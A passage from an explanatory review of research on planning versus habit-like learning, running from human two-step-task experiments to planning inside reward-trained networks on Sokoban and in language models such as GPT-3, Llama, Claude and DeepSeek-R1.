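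If the left option on the blue screen has just given 4 points, a player who plans with sequences should work out that choice 2 usually leads to that screen, and switch to choice 2 followed by left. Planning with sequences therefore no longer produces the model-free pattern, but cached values still do. In two experiments, people still showed that pattern and also showed signs of using sequences. Morris and Cushman concluded that people use both cached values and sequences.

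Morris and Cushman's result is good evidence that action sequences are not the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence against a planner with mistaken beliefs, because the experiments were designed to separate cached values from sequences. Morris and Cushman also left open whether model-free learning is the right description of habit. They wrote that if it is not, their findings would concern some other kind of unplanned behaviour.

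### More than two parts

Collins and Cockburn (2020) argue in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* that "model-based" and "model-free" each cover several processes that researchers should study separately. To plan, a person has to identify a goal, search a model for a way to reach it, and carry out the plan. If any of these steps fails, the person may keep working for an outcome they no longer want. A researcher might mistake this for a habit when the person forgot to update their goal or used the wrong model.

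The same problem arises when an experiment changes how much people seem to plan. In Otto and colleagues' experiment, people relied less on planning when they had a demanding second task. Their lower planning scores do not show whether the extra load affected their memory of the transitions, their memory of the rewards, or the process of combining them.

Planning and model-free learning also share some processes. Both a planner and a model-free learner need to judge how good an outcome is, which may depend on how hungry they are. They also need to turn values into choices, including deciding when to try an option that currently looks worse. Finally, both need to divide the world into states, and how they do this can greatly affect their behavior. The reward-as-cue agent, for example, learns in an ordinary model-free way and looks like a planner only because it treats the last trial's result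 as part of its current state.

People can also use a model of the world without planning. Someone who knows that one option wins whenever the other loses can update the cached values of both after trying only one. Other strategies involve neither planning nor cached values. A player who repeats a choice after a win and changes it after a loss would look model-free, although they only need to remember the last trial. Some players may follow superstitions, such as believing a win is due after several losses. An analysis that allows only two kinds of learning will classify each of these strategies as one or the other.

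Collins and Cockburn also note that people who are more goal-directed in other tests tend to show more model-based control, as the 2005 theory predicts. But researchers have found it much harder to link habits to model-free control. They have also had difficulty producing strong habits in the laboratory, even though model-free scores there are often high. If those scores measured habit, strong habits should be easier to find.

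The two algorithms are still useful, and Collins and Cockburn credit them with precise, testable theories and much of the progress in understanding dopamine. They also accept the considerable evidence that behaviour can depend on the consequences of actions or on familiar cues, but they object to assuming that each algorithm corresponds to one system in the brain.

### How much can one person's score reveal?

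Many studies compare people's values of $w$ with other traits, such as working memory or symptoms of compulsive behaviour. This requires a reliable score for each person, which is harder to get than a reliable group average. Most of the evidence that separates the two strategies comes from rare transitions, and a game of about 200 trials contains only about 60.

Shahar and colleagues tried to make the task's measures more reliable by using response times as well as choices. Their model treats a decision as evidence building up gradually until one option reaches a threshold, so quick and slow choices of the same option provide different information.

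Better estimates would make it safer to compare individuals, but they would not show what $w$ measures. A player who misunderstands the game in the same way every time could have a very stable score. That score might predict other traits, but researchers would be wrong to interpret it as a preference for habit.

### What survives the criticism

The devaluation experiments still show that an animal's behaviour can depend on what an outcome is currently worth to it. Other experiments weaken the causal link between an action and its outcome. If the animal then responds less, it is sensitive to what the action causes. Both findings hold whether the animal plans each time, uses a successor representation or relies on something else.

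Failing one of these tests is harder to interpret, for the reasons Collins and Cockburn give, and inferring a mechanism is harder still. In the two-step task, a habit can produce the planner's pattern and a confused planner can produce the model-free pattern, so neither pattern is enough to show which mechanism produced it.

Researchers can make a stronger case by combining behavioural tests with evidence from the brain. In their experiment with reversing transitions, Akam and colleagues recorded neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the front of the brain, and found activity that reflected which side port a mouse's choice was likely to lead to. They then used light to silence neurons there on about one trial in six, from the moment the mouse learned the result until its next choice.

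In 11 mice, the light reduced the effect of the last transition on the next choice but did not detectably change the effect of the last reward. It did not have the same effect in 12 control mice without the light-sensitive protein. The effect was also larger in mice that relied more on planning (a correlation of magnitude 0.91). So the brain seems to have at least one process for learning where actions lead that can be disrupted while learning from reward continues. This supports a real division within decision-making, but explaining the same mice's choices also required several other influences, so the result gives little reason to think there are exactly two systems.

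## Can a network trained only by reward learn to plan?

Networks trained only by reward can learn to plan. The best evidence comes from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where researchers have read and altered a network's plans. Networks trained similarly on the two-step task also showed the pattern of choices expected from a planner, but they probably used a shortcut.

### Learning without changing the weights

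A network with a memory can keep learning after its weights stop changing. Recurrent networks have this kind of memory because they feed some of their activity back into themselves at each step, so earlier events can affect later choices. In meta-reinforcement learning, researchers use reward to train a recurrent network on many related tasks until it can learn each new task through changes in its internal activity alone.

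Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, mostly used small networks with 48 memory units. At each step, the network received its last action and last reward, along with what it could currently see in tasks that had something to see. It produced a probability for each action and a prediction of future reward. A model-free algorithm then changed the weights $\theta$ roughly as follows:

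$$\Delta\theta\propto\left[G_t-V(h_t)\right]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is everything the network has experienced in the current task, $V(h_t)$ is the reward it predicted and $G_t$ is the reward that followed. The last term is the change in the weights that would make the chosen action $a_t$ more likely. The algorithm makes an action more likely in similar circumstances if it turns out better than predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse.

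The researchers cleared the network's memory before each new task and froze its weights before testing it. In one test, the network made five choices among 11 options. One option gave 5 points, nine gave 1 point, and the last gave between 0.1 and 1 point, with the exact amount showing which option gave 5. The trained network chose this informative option first and then the 5-point option on each of the four remaining choices. This earns $0.55+4\times5=20.55$ points on average, while trying the other ten options one by one until finding the 5-point option would earn about 11.

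The network therefore gave up some immediate reward for information it could use later. But it may not have predicted this benefit. The informative option was always in the same place, so a fixed rule of trying that option first and then following its clue would produce the same choices.

### A planner's pattern in the two-step task

Wang and colleagues then gave a network a version of the two-step task in which planning increased reward. Each first choice led to its usual second screen 75% of the time. One screen gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and neither required a choice. An agent that always made the better first choice would be rewarded on 70% of trials, and one that chose at random on 50%. The better screen changed at random between games of ten trials, but the transition probabilities stayed the same throughout training.

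With its weights frozen, the network showed the pattern expected of a planner and no sign of the pattern expected of a model-free learner. When the researchers trained a network without giving it its rewards as input, it performed at chance.

Wang and colleagues warned that the network might not be planning. They cited Akam and colleagues' finding that a model-free agent can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation in the right way, and they suspected that their network worked like this.

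In 2018, Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and five co-authors returned to the task in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They proposed that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex in much the same way as their algorithm trained the network. This time, common transitions happened 80% of the time, and before each trial there was a 2.5% chance that the two screens' reward probabilities would swap. They trained eight networks, each for 10,000 games of 100 trials, and all eight showed the planner's pattern.

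Two further analyses seemed to support planning. The networks' choices depended on the previous five trials in much the same way as rats' choices had in an earlier experiment. This counts against the reward-as-cue strategy, which uses only the last trial. In the second analysis, a simulated planner's reward prediction errors explained 89% of the variation in one network's errors. Model-free errors explained almost none of it once the researchers had removed the overlap with the planner's errors.

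However, the simulated planner made its predictions by estimating which of the two screens was currently the good one. Akam and colleagues' latent-state strategy uses the same estimate without planning, so it could produce much the same prediction errors.

In a conference poster, *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) tried to separate these possibilities. They trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted four kinds of strategy to the networks' choices: model-free, reward-as-cue, model-based and latent-state. The model-based and latent-state strategies fitted best overall, but only the latent-state strategy correctly predicted how the probability of each choice changed from trial to trial. The networks' activity fell into groups according to which second screen had appeared and whether a reward had followed. Within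 each group, the activity varied along a curve that roughly tracked how likely the network was to take each action.

The networks moved closer to the latent-state strategy the longer they trained. This makes sense because the transitions never changed, so training by reward would not have favoured the extra step of working out where each choice leads.

A wider range of tasks may leave less room for such shortcuts. Wang and colleagues cited Ilin and colleagues (2007), who trained recurrent networks on random mazes. Those networks came close to carrying out dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each place from the values of the places it leads to.

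### A pressure to be simple

Some training methods reward simplicity as well as success. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to explain why people might have both habits and deliberate control. The paper's agent contains two recurrent networks that receive the same inputs. A default network outputs a probability for each action, and a control network can replace these probabilities with its own.

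Training aims to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\lambda\left[L(\pi_0)+L(\pi\mid\pi_0)\right]$$

The first term is the agent's expected total reward under the control network's policy, $\pi$. The second, $L(\pi_0)$, measures the complexity of the default network, whose policy is $\pi_0$. The researchers applied this complexity penalty by adding noise to the default network's activity, so that storing more detailed information in its weights increases the penalty. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the two penalties count relative to reward.

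The last term is the cost of overriding the default. It measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

$$L(\pi\mid\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Suppose the default network gives turning left a probability of 0.9 and turning right 0.1. If the control network always turns left here, the penalty is $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or about 0.15 bits. If it always turns right, the penalty is $\log_2(1/0.1)$, or about 3.3 bits. The agent should turn right only when the extra reward outweighs the difference in penalty. The default network can reduce the penalty by learning to predict what the control network usually does.

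In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two places in a grid the agent should go to, and it indicated one place more often than the other. The complete agent learned to reach both. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent always went to the more frequently cued place, regardless of the current cue.

To find out why, Moskovitz and colleagues added a layer that showed which inputs the default network was using. The default network had learned to ignore the goal cue. Because one goal was more common, the cue was less useful than the other inputs for predicting the control network's actions, and using it wasn't worth the added complexity. They compared the network's behavior to that of people with damage to the front of the brain, who may head for a familiar place when asked to go somewhere else.

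The default network still travels to a definite place, so an observer might easily mistake it for a goal-directed agent. Changing the goal shows that it isn't one. But the complete agent's success at both goals doesn't prove that it plans, because it may have a stored response for each goal, just as the delivery robot may have one for every request.

The agent also reproduced an effect of long practice. The researchers first rewarded it for one action and then gave the rewards whether or not it took that action. The longer the first stage had lasted, the more slowly the agent gave the action up. Practice had made the default network strongly favour the action, so the control network incurred a penalty for doing anything else. Removing the default network weakened the effect.

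The results from the two-step task were less clear. Moskovitz and colleagues used a version in which the transitions sometimes reversed, with a signal marking each reversal. With some "carefully-chosen" settings, the control network showed the planner's pattern and the default network showed the model-free pattern. In most of the settings they tried, the patterns were mixed, and either one could appear in either network. Pressure to be simple can therefore produce a division like the one psychologists proposed in 2005, but doesn't do so reliably.

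### Why Sokoban is a better test

Sokoban is much harder than the two-step task to solve with a few fixed rules. In the version most researchers use, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid, and the walls, boxes and targets change position from level to level. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so it can't get a box out of a corner.

Irreversible moves give an agent a reason to plan before it acts. If it could undo every move, it could start with a rough plan and fix mistakes as they appeared. In Sokoban, it may not discover that an early push was wrong until many moves later, when it can no longer fix the mistake.

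The network in *An investigation of model-free planning*, known as a DRC network, has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Its memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. The same small set of weights updates each square using information from nearby squares, so what the network learns about pushing a box in one place applies everywhere. Nothing in it was built specifically for planning, and it was trained with a model-free algorithm from the same family as the one Wang and colleagues used. The agent received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target and −1 for taking one off, with a small penalty for every step.

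After a billion steps of training on 900,000 levels, the DRC network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. A network designed to simulate the game forwards solved 84%, and another designed to imitate a standard planning method solved 56%. Although the DRC network had trained on levels with four boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

A high score could still come from good rules of thumb, since an ordinary image-processing network solved 96% of the levels. To test for planning more specifically, the researchers gave the agent extra computing time by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. This could help a network that was still working out a plan, but not one that looked up a response to the board. The extra steps improved the DRC networks' results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. They did not help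 a simpler recurrent network whose memory was not laid out like the board.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and studied how the extra time helped. On levels that the network could solve with six extra steps but not without them, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it had no extra time. It seems to have taken an obvious early reward before computing whether the other boxes could still reach their targets.

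### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a DRC network. They would call the network a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

The researchers began by training probes to predict the agent's future actions from its internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off that square later in the level and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square and from which side. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square. The probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself, so the network must have already computed much of this information.

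Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop during the first few steps of a level, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. In one example, the network began with a direct route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target it would push a box to. When the agent stood still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate.

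The researchers also added and removed walls during a level, and the network adjusted its plan, which resembles transition revaluation. But these were selected examples, and the researchers did not report how often the network adjusted successfully.

To check that the agent used the plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long route to the solution. The agent normally took the short one. The researchers then altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one it would never use, and the first step of the long route as one it would take. They counted the change as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

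| Layer altered | Agent walked the longer route | Agent pushed a box along the longer route |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| Second | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Third | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Random changes of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time in changing where the agent walked, and between 4% and 32% of the time in changing a box's route. The intended changes affected only a few squares, so the network had to fill in the rest of the long route itself. That is hard to explain if the activity merely reflected a decision the network had made in some other way.

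The researchers had made these simple levels by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues tested harder ones, where their probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Changing the plan for a box changed its movement as intended in 49% of cases. Many of the failures involved moves that would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when Taufeeque's team counted every case where they could get the box to move in any of the three other directions without trapping it. When they pushed the network towards a poor plan and then stopped interfering, it usually formed and followed a better one.

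### When the plans appeared in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well the probes could read its plans and how many more levels it solved when given five extra steps. The two measures rose together, and the network began to benefit reliably from the extra steps only when the probes could read its plans fairly well.

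In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, most of the benefit from extra time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. The benefit then grew slowly on hard levels until about 200 million steps, when it levelled off, but it shrank slightly on medium levels later in training. The researchers suggested that the network had learned when to take more time on its own, so forcing it to wait made less difference.

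There is good evidence that it learned this. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost points for every step. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. They tended to begin when the plan was poor, and the plan improved faster during them than at comparable moments in other levels. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. The researchers then trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these networks replaced many of the circles with waiting.

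By circling, the network delayed its progress to gain time to think, much as an agent should, under theories of the value of computation, when a better decision is worth more than the delay. Nobody had programmed it to weigh the benefit of thinking against the delay. Some circles were probably accidental, and the experiments don't show that the network estimates the benefit of thinking before each one.

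### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the network's planning method from its weights. The network's memory has 96 channels, each working like a map of the board. They found that 59 of these channels store parts of the plan. For example, high activity on one square of a "push right" map means a box on that square will go right.

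The plan develops in several stages:

1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets as possible parts of a route.
2. Some of its weights spread this activity from square to square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. A route usually continues in a straight line and turns when it can't go further.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops the route. The negative activity can also spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, leaving room for an alternative.
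4. When routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

The weights in the second stage encode how each action changes a position. For instance, they shift activity on the "push right" map one square to the right, where a pushed box would go. The researchers describe this as part of a learned transition model, which the training algorithm did not supply.

To test this account, the researchers erased what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps. The network's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers found similar plan-building weights in four other networks they had trained separately. Making these weights 1.4 times stronger allowed the network to solve a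 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer walls.

A model-based agent, in the psychologists' sense, compares the total rewards of several complete plans. The network may instead improve a plan step by step. Taufeeque and colleagues reached this conclusion, with low confidence, in their 2024 study. They looked for a stored value for each plan and did not find one, and levels that required more work from a standard search program did not take the network more thinking time.

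Even so, the DRC network comes close to meeting the definition of an explicitly goal-directed agent. It represents the targets, uses what it has learned about how boxes move to find routes to them, and acts on those routes. However, its goal is always to get boxes onto targets, and these experiments don't show whether it could plan for a different goal.

Jenner and colleagues (2024) also found signs of looking ahead in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program. According to Bush and colleagues, that work did not investigate whether the network has a wider ability to plan. Leela is also a weaker test of learning from reward alone, because its network learns from games played with the help of a search program.

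### What the successful cases share

The networks that learned to plan faced a huge number of situations that all followed the same rules. A DRC network cannot store a separate solution for every Sokoban level, but it can learn how a push moves a box and apply that in every level. The two-step networks faced only two hidden situations, so they could store a good response to each. Ilin and colleagues' random mazes are closer to Sokoban in this respect.

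The targets also move from one Sokoban level to the next, so a network that ignored them would rarely succeed. In Moskovitz and colleagues' agent, the control network needed the goal cue to earn its reward, while the default network could usually predict the right action without the cue and learned to ignore it.

A third common feature is enough computation between seeing a problem and committing to an action. DRC networks go through their layers several times per move and keep unfinished plans in memory. Memory alone was not enough, since the recurrent network without a board-like layout solved only 74% of the Sokoban levels. Planning does not seem to require a recurrent network, because Bush and colleagues also found evidence of it in an ordinary image-processing network with many layers. They also found evidence of planning in a DRC network that played a simplified version of Pac-Man.

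Irreversible mistakes probably helped the agent learn to plan in Sokoban by making early planning valuable, but the experiments did not compare Sokoban with an otherwise identical game in which the agent could pull boxes back. Sokoban and the two-step task differ in the number of levels, the design of the network and the consequences of mistakes, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. Bush and colleagues called for experiments on how each factor affects whether an agent learns to plan, and left open whether a general-purpose network would do so in an environment less orderly than a grid.

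## Do language models plan or repeat what worked?

Language models are general-purpose networks, and text is far less orderly than a Sokoban board. A language model that reasons in writing before it answers can work through consequences much as a planner does. There is less evidence about what a model does when it answers immediately. Early language models showed the planner's pattern in the two-step task, but they could have produced it without planning.

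### From predicting text to earning reward

The networks in the Sokoban and two-step experiments were trained with reward from the start, but a language model first learns to predict human writing. Developers split large amounts of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjust the model's weights so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. The model's predictions do not affect what comes next in the text, so it has no reward to plan for. But people wrote much of that text while pursuing goals, and predicting a worked solution or a chess commentary may require some grasp of what the writer is trying to do.

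Learning to predict one step ahead can lead a network to represent information about the more distant future. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that learned to predict the next move of a walker on a grid. The walker moved at random but had to reach a fixed endpoint after 20 moves. The transformers used the moves so far to track the walker's position and the elapsed time. Those two facts are enough to predict the rest of the walk as well as possible, although the training only required predicting the next move. The walker had a destination, but the transformers only predicted its moves and had no choices to make.

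Developers usually go on to train a language model with reward. They may reward answers that people prefer, correct solutions or completed tasks. The model's own output now determines its reward, as in the earlier experiments. However, the model has already learned to imitate many kinds of human reasoning, so reward may strengthen planning it picked up from text instead of creating it.

### The two-step task in words

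Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 a written version of the two-step task. In each round, the model chose a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, with the same chances of a common or rare transition as in the original task. It then traded with one of two aliens and received either treasure or junk. They added each result to the prompt, so GPT-3 could learn during the game without any change to its weights. They ran 200 games of 20 rounds each.

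After rare transitions, GPT-3 chose as a planner would, whether it had found treasure or junk. Binz and Schulz took this as a sign of deliberate, model-based choice. They also noted that it fitted poorly with another of their results, in which GPT-3 gave the obvious but wrong answer to each of three trick questions.

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) used the same procedure to compare 35 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of Llama 2. Each model's score measured how much the effect of a reward on the next first choice depended on the transition, scaled so that a random player scored 0 and the average person 1. GPT-4 scored well above 1, and larger models tended to score higher.

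Coda-Forno and colleagues also asked five of the models to reason before choosing. Telling them to break the problem into smaller steps raised their average score by 65%, and telling them to identify the key concepts and principles first raised it by 119%. The researchers called this comparison preliminary, but it suggests that written reasoning can change which strategy a model appears to use.

### Could the models have known what to do?

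The wording of the prompts made the planner's pattern easy to produce. In the original game, people had to learn which symbol usually led to which screen, but the *CogBench* prompt names each spaceship after its usual destination. Suppose the model boarded the ship to planet Y, arrived at planet X and found treasure. A planner would now choose the ship to planet X, and the model can make the same choice by repeating the name of the planet where it found the treasure. If it found junk there instead, it only has to name the other planet to match a planner.

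This is the reward-as-cue strategy that Akam and colleagues described, except that the names supply rules an animal would have to learn through long practice. Neither study tested whether the models used this strategy. Researchers could test this by giving the ships meaningless names and occasionally reversing where they usually go.

The task may also have appeared in the models' training data. Binz and Schulz considered this a serious problem for the famous puzzles they gave GPT-3. It answered six of 12 correctly and made typically human mistakes on the rest, but small changes to the puzzles led to wrong answers. For example, it correctly chose which of four cards to turn over, but failed when the researchers reversed the order of the cards.

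A program generated each round of the two-step game, so GPT-3 could not have memorised the results. But published papers on the task, some with spaceship stories, could have taught it how a planner is supposed to respond to a rare transition. Neither study rules out this explanation.

Another of Binz and Schulz's experiments gives reason to doubt that GPT-3 was predicting consequences. They told GPT-3 about wine casks containing substances A, B and C, and asked what would happen if someone added B by hand. In one version, A caused both B and C, so adding B should not have affected C. In the other, B caused A and A caused C, so adding B should have made C more likely. GPT-3 made the same predictions in both versions.

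Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) have since used the two-step task in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* to measure how closely the choices of newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched those of human players. A close match would not show whether those models plan when they play for themselves.

### Prediction errors inside Llama

Looking inside a model can provide evidence that its choices cannot. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) studied Meta's Llama 3 70B as it played a simpler two-step game with fixed transitions and rewards. Llama often found the best route by trial and error, while a smaller version with 8 billion weights did no better than chance.

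A model-free learner that counted later rewards fit Llama's choices better than one that counted only immediate rewards. The researchers did not compare it with a planner. In a game where nothing changes, a planner and a model-free learner eventually make the same choices, so this result doesn't show which method Llama used.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few simpler features, on Llama's activity. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the simulated learner's reward prediction error. It also jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or transitions partway through a game. When they set this feature to zero, Llama played worse and its choices looked less like those of the model-free learner, which shows that the feature affected Llama's choices.

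Demircan and colleagues also found something similar to a successor representation. They gave Llama about 400 steps from a random walk, without rewards, between 15 places that formed three clusters. Features inside Llama matched a successor table more closely (maximum correlation 0.62) than a table of single steps (0.49). Switching off the feature most closely related to the successor table's prediction errors reduced Llama's accuracy at predicting the next place from 24.3% to 18.9%. Each place had about four neighbours, so even a perfect predictor would be right only about a quarter of the time.

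A learner uses prediction errors to build cached values or a successor table, so these findings fit stored knowledge at least as well as fresh planning. If Llama chose its actions with a successor table, it should adapt more easily to changed rewards than to changed routes. The random walk could not test this because it involved no rewards or choices. The evidence also comes from a single model, and the researchers had to train new autoencoders for each task.

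### Planning a rhyme

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found more direct evidence of planning in 2025, when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit", became active. The model normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led to "green", even though this did not rhyme.

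Claude had represented an outcome in advance and chosen earlier words to suit it. This resembles the experiments that altered a Sokoban network's plan. The result does not show whether Claude predicted several complete lines and compared them. The plan also covered only a line of verse, and Claude had been trained on many rhymes.

### Is the current approach working?

Language models also seem to track whether what they are doing is likely to succeed. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a signal of this in Alibaba's model Qwen3-8B. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrote paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. The player was told only whether each attempt had succeeded.

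The researchers took the first paragraph after the player discovered the rule and compared Qwen's average activity before and after the text satisfied that rule. They called the difference, a direction in the model's activity, the value axis. The axis also worked for rules they had not used to find it. A token from after the text satisfied the rule scored higher than one from before more than 95% of the time.

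The direction also mattered outside this game. On difficult maths problems, Qwen's activity along it was higher when the model judged its answer correct, and dropped just before the model abandoned an approach. Increasing this activity made Qwen less likely to backtrack, and decreasing it made backtracking more likely.

This signal seems to reflect confidence in the current attempt more than the appeal of an outcome. After Jiang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen to pick a particular word from a list, the share of trials on which that word had the highest value rose from 21% to 36%. But raising the value of a word in the list the model was reading did not make it pick that word more often. The signal also isn't quite an estimate of the value of computation, because a model might have little chance of solving a problem and also nothing to gain from thinking about it further.

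Jiang and colleagues mainly studied one small model and did not establish whether the signal came from learning to predict text or from later training. They also acknowledged that their method could have picked up unrelated features of the hidden-rule game.

### What maze training changed

In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how reward training affects a signal of this kind. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, moved through a written maze in which an unavoidable wind carried it onto a tile worth either 15 points or −15. In half the cases, a message three steps earlier told the model where the wind would take it. The researchers found a direction in the model's activity that separated good outcomes from bad ones.

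Before any maze training, pushing the model's activity along this direction changed 3.8% of its actions, while pushing it equally far in random directions changed at most 1%. Yet the model hardly depended on the direction normally. It acted differently after good and bad announcements, and removing the direction from three layers reduced that difference by only 1.8%. Being able to steer a model along a direction therefore does not prove that the model normally uses that direction.

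Li and colleagues then trained the model with reward on mazes, using a method from Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, and repeated their tests:

| Measure | Before maze training | After maze training |
|---|---|---|
| Direction's share of what the researchers could predict about future reward | 3.3% | 37.6% |
| Fall in the difference between reactions to good and bad news when they removed the direction | 1.8% | 19.3% |
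| Accuracy above chance that the direction kept when there had been no announcement | 24% | 40% |

Training with reward therefore linked the direction much more closely to both future reward and action. The last row shows that the reading still depended heavily on whether the model could predict its score in advance, even when the score was given in the same words, so the direction was not a simple measure of how good an outcome was.

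These results come from one training run. In another run with different settings, the share in the first row rose to only 8.8%. The change also does not show that the model had begun to plan, because a cached value can predict future reward and guide action without planning. Reward and transition revaluation tests in the maze would give better evidence of whether it plans.

### Learning to reason by reward

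Reward can also train a model to think in writing before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an influential example. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned to predict text and trained it on problems in maths, coding and logic. The model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, earned reward for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. At this stage, DeepSeek did not show it examples of good reasoning or reward individual steps in its reasoning.

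For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm compared the reward for each answer, $r_i$, with the rewards for the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes everything in that answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm does not identify which steps led to the right answer, but steps that often help will appear in more of the correct answers.

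During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point, it began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. DeepSeek later trained the full R1 model with additional examples and rewards, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

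In the terms used for animals and people, this looks more like planning than repeating old answers. The model can try a line of reasoning, see where it leads and abandon it before answering. As with the Sokoban networks, model-free training reinforced a useful run-time computation. But reward may also have taught the model habits of reasoning, such as checking its work whenever a problem looks a certain way. Such a habit can still lead to planning, just as someone who looks at a map out of habit may then use it to plan a route.

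As in Sokoban, the goal never changed during training, so the model's success does not show whether it would plan equally well for a different goal.

### Charging a model for thinking

DeepSeek limited the length of R1-Zero's answers but did not penalize it for the tokens it used within that limit. When the company doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens late in training, both accuracy and length jumped. The training therefore left out the penalty for thinking that theories of human planning include.

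De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based a reward on the value of computation. If $x$ is a question, $y$ its correct answer and $z$ the model's written reasoning, the reward is

$$R=\log\pi(y\mid z,x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,l(z).$$

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability that the model, $\pi$, gives to the correct answer. The length of the reasoning in tokens is $l(z)$, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token, which the researchers set to 0.1.

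Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without reasoning. One attempt uses 40 tokens of reasoning and raises this to 0.8, while another uses 100 tokens and raises it to 0.9. The reward is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the probability rises, minus 0.1 per token, so the two attempts receive $1.39-4=-2.61$ and $1.50-10=-8.50$. The longer attempt's 60 extra tokens add only about 0.1 to the first term but 6 to the penalty. If these are the only two attempts, the method keeps the shorter one as a training example and discards the other.

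An agent has to estimate the value of computation before it thinks, but De Sabbata and colleagues' method calculates the benefit afterwards, using the correct answer. The method also keeps attempts that score above the average for the same question, even if the reward is negative. The trained model may therefore learn which questions are usually worth more thought without estimating the value of thinking each time. People in He and colleagues' experiment seemed to learn how much to plan in a similar way.

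The researchers trained two Llama models on questions about science, common sense, maths and logic. They compared their method with an earlier one, STaR, which keeps reasoning that leads to a correct answer regardless of its length:

| Model | Training method | Accuracy | Average tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | With a charge for thinking | 50.1% | 171 |
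| Llama 3.1 8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With a charge for thinking | 63.5% | 146 |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but the models clearly used fewer tokens. They shortened their responses more on questions that the original model could answer without reasoning, by up to 50% for the smaller model. Penalizing a model for thinking can therefore teach it to reserve its reasoning for harder problems. The penalty could also favour stored answers in familiar situations, as practice does in some animals, although this experiment did not test for habits.

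### Models that imitate human choices

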